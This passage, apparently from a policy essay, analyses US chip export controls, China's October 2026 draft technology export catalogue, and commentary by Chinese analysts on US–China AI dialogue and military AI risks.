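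The self-reliance claim is the hardest to test because nobody can observe how far China would have got without the controls. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* says that China responded to the controls with an all-out effort to develop its own chips, and that restrictions alone are not enough to keep the United States ahead. Mathieu Duchâtel of the Institut Montaigne in Paris calls China's chip policy a "relentless steamroller" and lists targets for 2026 to 2030 that include 600 billion chips a year and breakthroughs in the 3-to-5-nanometre range, close to the most advanced now in production. But these are only targets, and China was spending heavily on chips well before 2022.

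Some evidence points the other way, since Chinese companies would have little reason to rent American chips in Southeast Asia if they could get enough good ones at home. Chinese statements also differ, with People's Daily saying that the controls cannot hold China back and Guo complaining that they suppress its high-tech industries. Both could be right if the controls hurt China now but lead to a stronger Chinese chip industry later. An American who expects the next few years of AI to matter most could then accept the whole prediction and still want the controls.

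### China's draft controls of October 2026

On 16 October, a month before the US rule, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft revision of the country's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with permission. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports 40 additions, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The draft would ban the export of 14 of these technologies and restrict the other 26.

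The AI bans cover the core technology for large models trained on sensitive national data and for AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure. The restricted list includes voiceprint recognition, three-dimensional flash memory, and methods for designing AI chips with stacked or closely packed components. Technology already released as open source or published in academic papers is exempt.

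The ministry says the revision is routine and aimed at no particular country. It is hard to accept that it is routine, because the July 2025 revision of the same catalogue made one addition, three removals and one change, according to Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025). Cui Fan, a trade professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, offered a better defence when he told Global Times that the United States, the EU, Japan and others all manage technology exports, and that the catalogue stops foreigners from "cherry-picking" Chinese advances while denying China their own. In an earlier discussion reported in Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*, he called China's controls more restrained than America's and non-discriminatory in principle.

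The draft does differ from the US rule in important ways. It covers technology leaving China and does not restrict whom a Brazilian company may serve. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that some digital services would stay outside the controls on large models, so a foreigner could use a Chinese model online even where the company could not hand over the technology behind it. The US rule restricts such remote use, though of chips rather than models. The draft also exempts open-source technology, which is the main way developing countries get Chinese AI.

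Cui's point about discrimination is weaker. Xinhua's *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) reports that in June 2026 China barred exports to ten American organisations of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. An order that August tightened controls on drone-related goods for the United States by name, according to a weekly bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre (2026). China's rare-earth measures of 2025 also applied beyond its borders, a practice it condemns as long-arm jurisdiction.

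The greatest difficulty is that national security does not easily justify all of the draft's restrictions. It can justify restricting AI agents built for the armed forces, but the draft also bans exports of technology for perovskite solar cells, a newer and potentially more efficient kind in which Chinese companies lead. A solar executive quoted by Global Times described the approach as opening up mature technologies while "precisely safeguarding advanced ones". This is industrial policy, and it resembles what Guo accuses the United States of doing. It is also hard to reconcile with the Global AI Governance Initiative's call to share AI knowledge.

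China's own conduct is inconsistent with the broadest version of its criticism of the United States, that restricting advanced technology is wrong in itself, but it does not make the rest of that criticism false. A CIIS writer could still make the better arguments that the US controls are too broad or that they bind people outside American territory.

### The case for talking

In August 2024, Yuan argued mainly for dialogue between China and the United States, using the coming US presidential election as her example. She described fake images of Donald Trump's arrest, robocalls in Joe Biden's voice telling people in New Hampshire not to vote, and a cloned voice of Kamala Harris. She wrote that deepfakes and disinformation are "weapons of mass distraction" that can divide a society and cause unrest. Americans feared for their elections, while China worried about "malign actors" using AI to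 stir up unrest at home. She argued that the two governments could discuss AI because both wanted to regulate it.

The steps she proposed were general. The two countries should:

- come to understand each other's legitimate concerns
- learn from each other's best practices
- cooperate to reduce risks and build confidence
- work together on frameworks for developing and using AI

She argued that cooperation was possible, citing the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI safety that both countries signed in November 2023, and their support for each other's UN resolutions. She did not propose a hotline, a duty to report accidents or joint testing of models.

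Elections were an odd subject for cooperation because, as Yuan acknowledged, American politicians were accusing China of using AI to interfere in US elections. The two concerns also overlap less than she implies. Faking a candidate's voice is deception, but a government worried about "social unrest" may also want to suppress true statements or peaceful protest, which the United States could hardly help it do.

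Yuan's more general point holds up better. She listed export controls among the obstacles to dialogue but did not make removing them a condition for it. That is sensible, because an accident or terrorist attack involving AI can harm both rivals, whoever is ahead. In her April 2024 commentary on relations after Henry Kissinger, she had already called for a "floor" under the relationship to prevent breakdowns, and the article on AI applies much the same idea.

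The talks were under way before she wrote. Xi and Biden had agreed on them in San Francisco in November 2023, and officials first met the following May. Less than two weeks after her article, Wang Yi met Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, in Beijing. The Chinese statement in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* pointed to a second round. The timing is not evidence of her influence, since governments prepare such meetings well in advance. In November 2024 Xi and Biden agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, calls this a clear red line for military AI.

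Trump then returned to office, and in May 2026 the two governments agreed to open a dialogue on AI. Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese policy, wrote that their first dedicated talks on AI safety since his return were reportedly planned for mid-September. China's draft controls and the US rule followed within about two months. The first round of talks, in 2024, also took place while chip controls were in force, so the controls don't make talks impossible. But Guo's complaint that the November rule broke existing understandings suggests that each new restriction makes talks harder to sustain.

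### Military AI and loss of control

In her article, Yuan says little about the dangers that safety talks would probably have to cover. She writes that "AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction would be devastating to humanity", but moves on to disinformation in the same sentence. She does not discuss autonomous weapons, AI in nuclear command or the possibility that people could lose control of an advanced system. She cites the Bletchley Declaration, which raises problems of control, as proof that the two countries can cooperate, but does not discuss its contents. The most concrete result of the talks concerned nuclear weapons, which she had barely mentioned.

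Official policy goes further. The Global AI Governance Initiative calls for human control of AI and for prudence in its military use. Cai's article in CIIS's journal puts development and access first, and none of the four problems it starts from is about weapons or runaway systems. Yuan's commentary focuses first on election security. One commentary and one article by an outsider are too little to show what the institute as a whole thinks about either danger, and Yuan was writing in 2024, when AI agents could do far less on their own.

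Tsinghua CISS, also in Beijing, has been more specific. Its paper on the renewed dialogue proposes organising the talks around three kinds of risk described in the International AI Safety Report, a review by an international group of experts: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and systemic risks. It also discusses cooperation when AI fails unexpectedly. This agenda is more workable than Yuan's because neither government has to admit to anything before discussing how to keep terrorists from using AI or whom to call after an accident.
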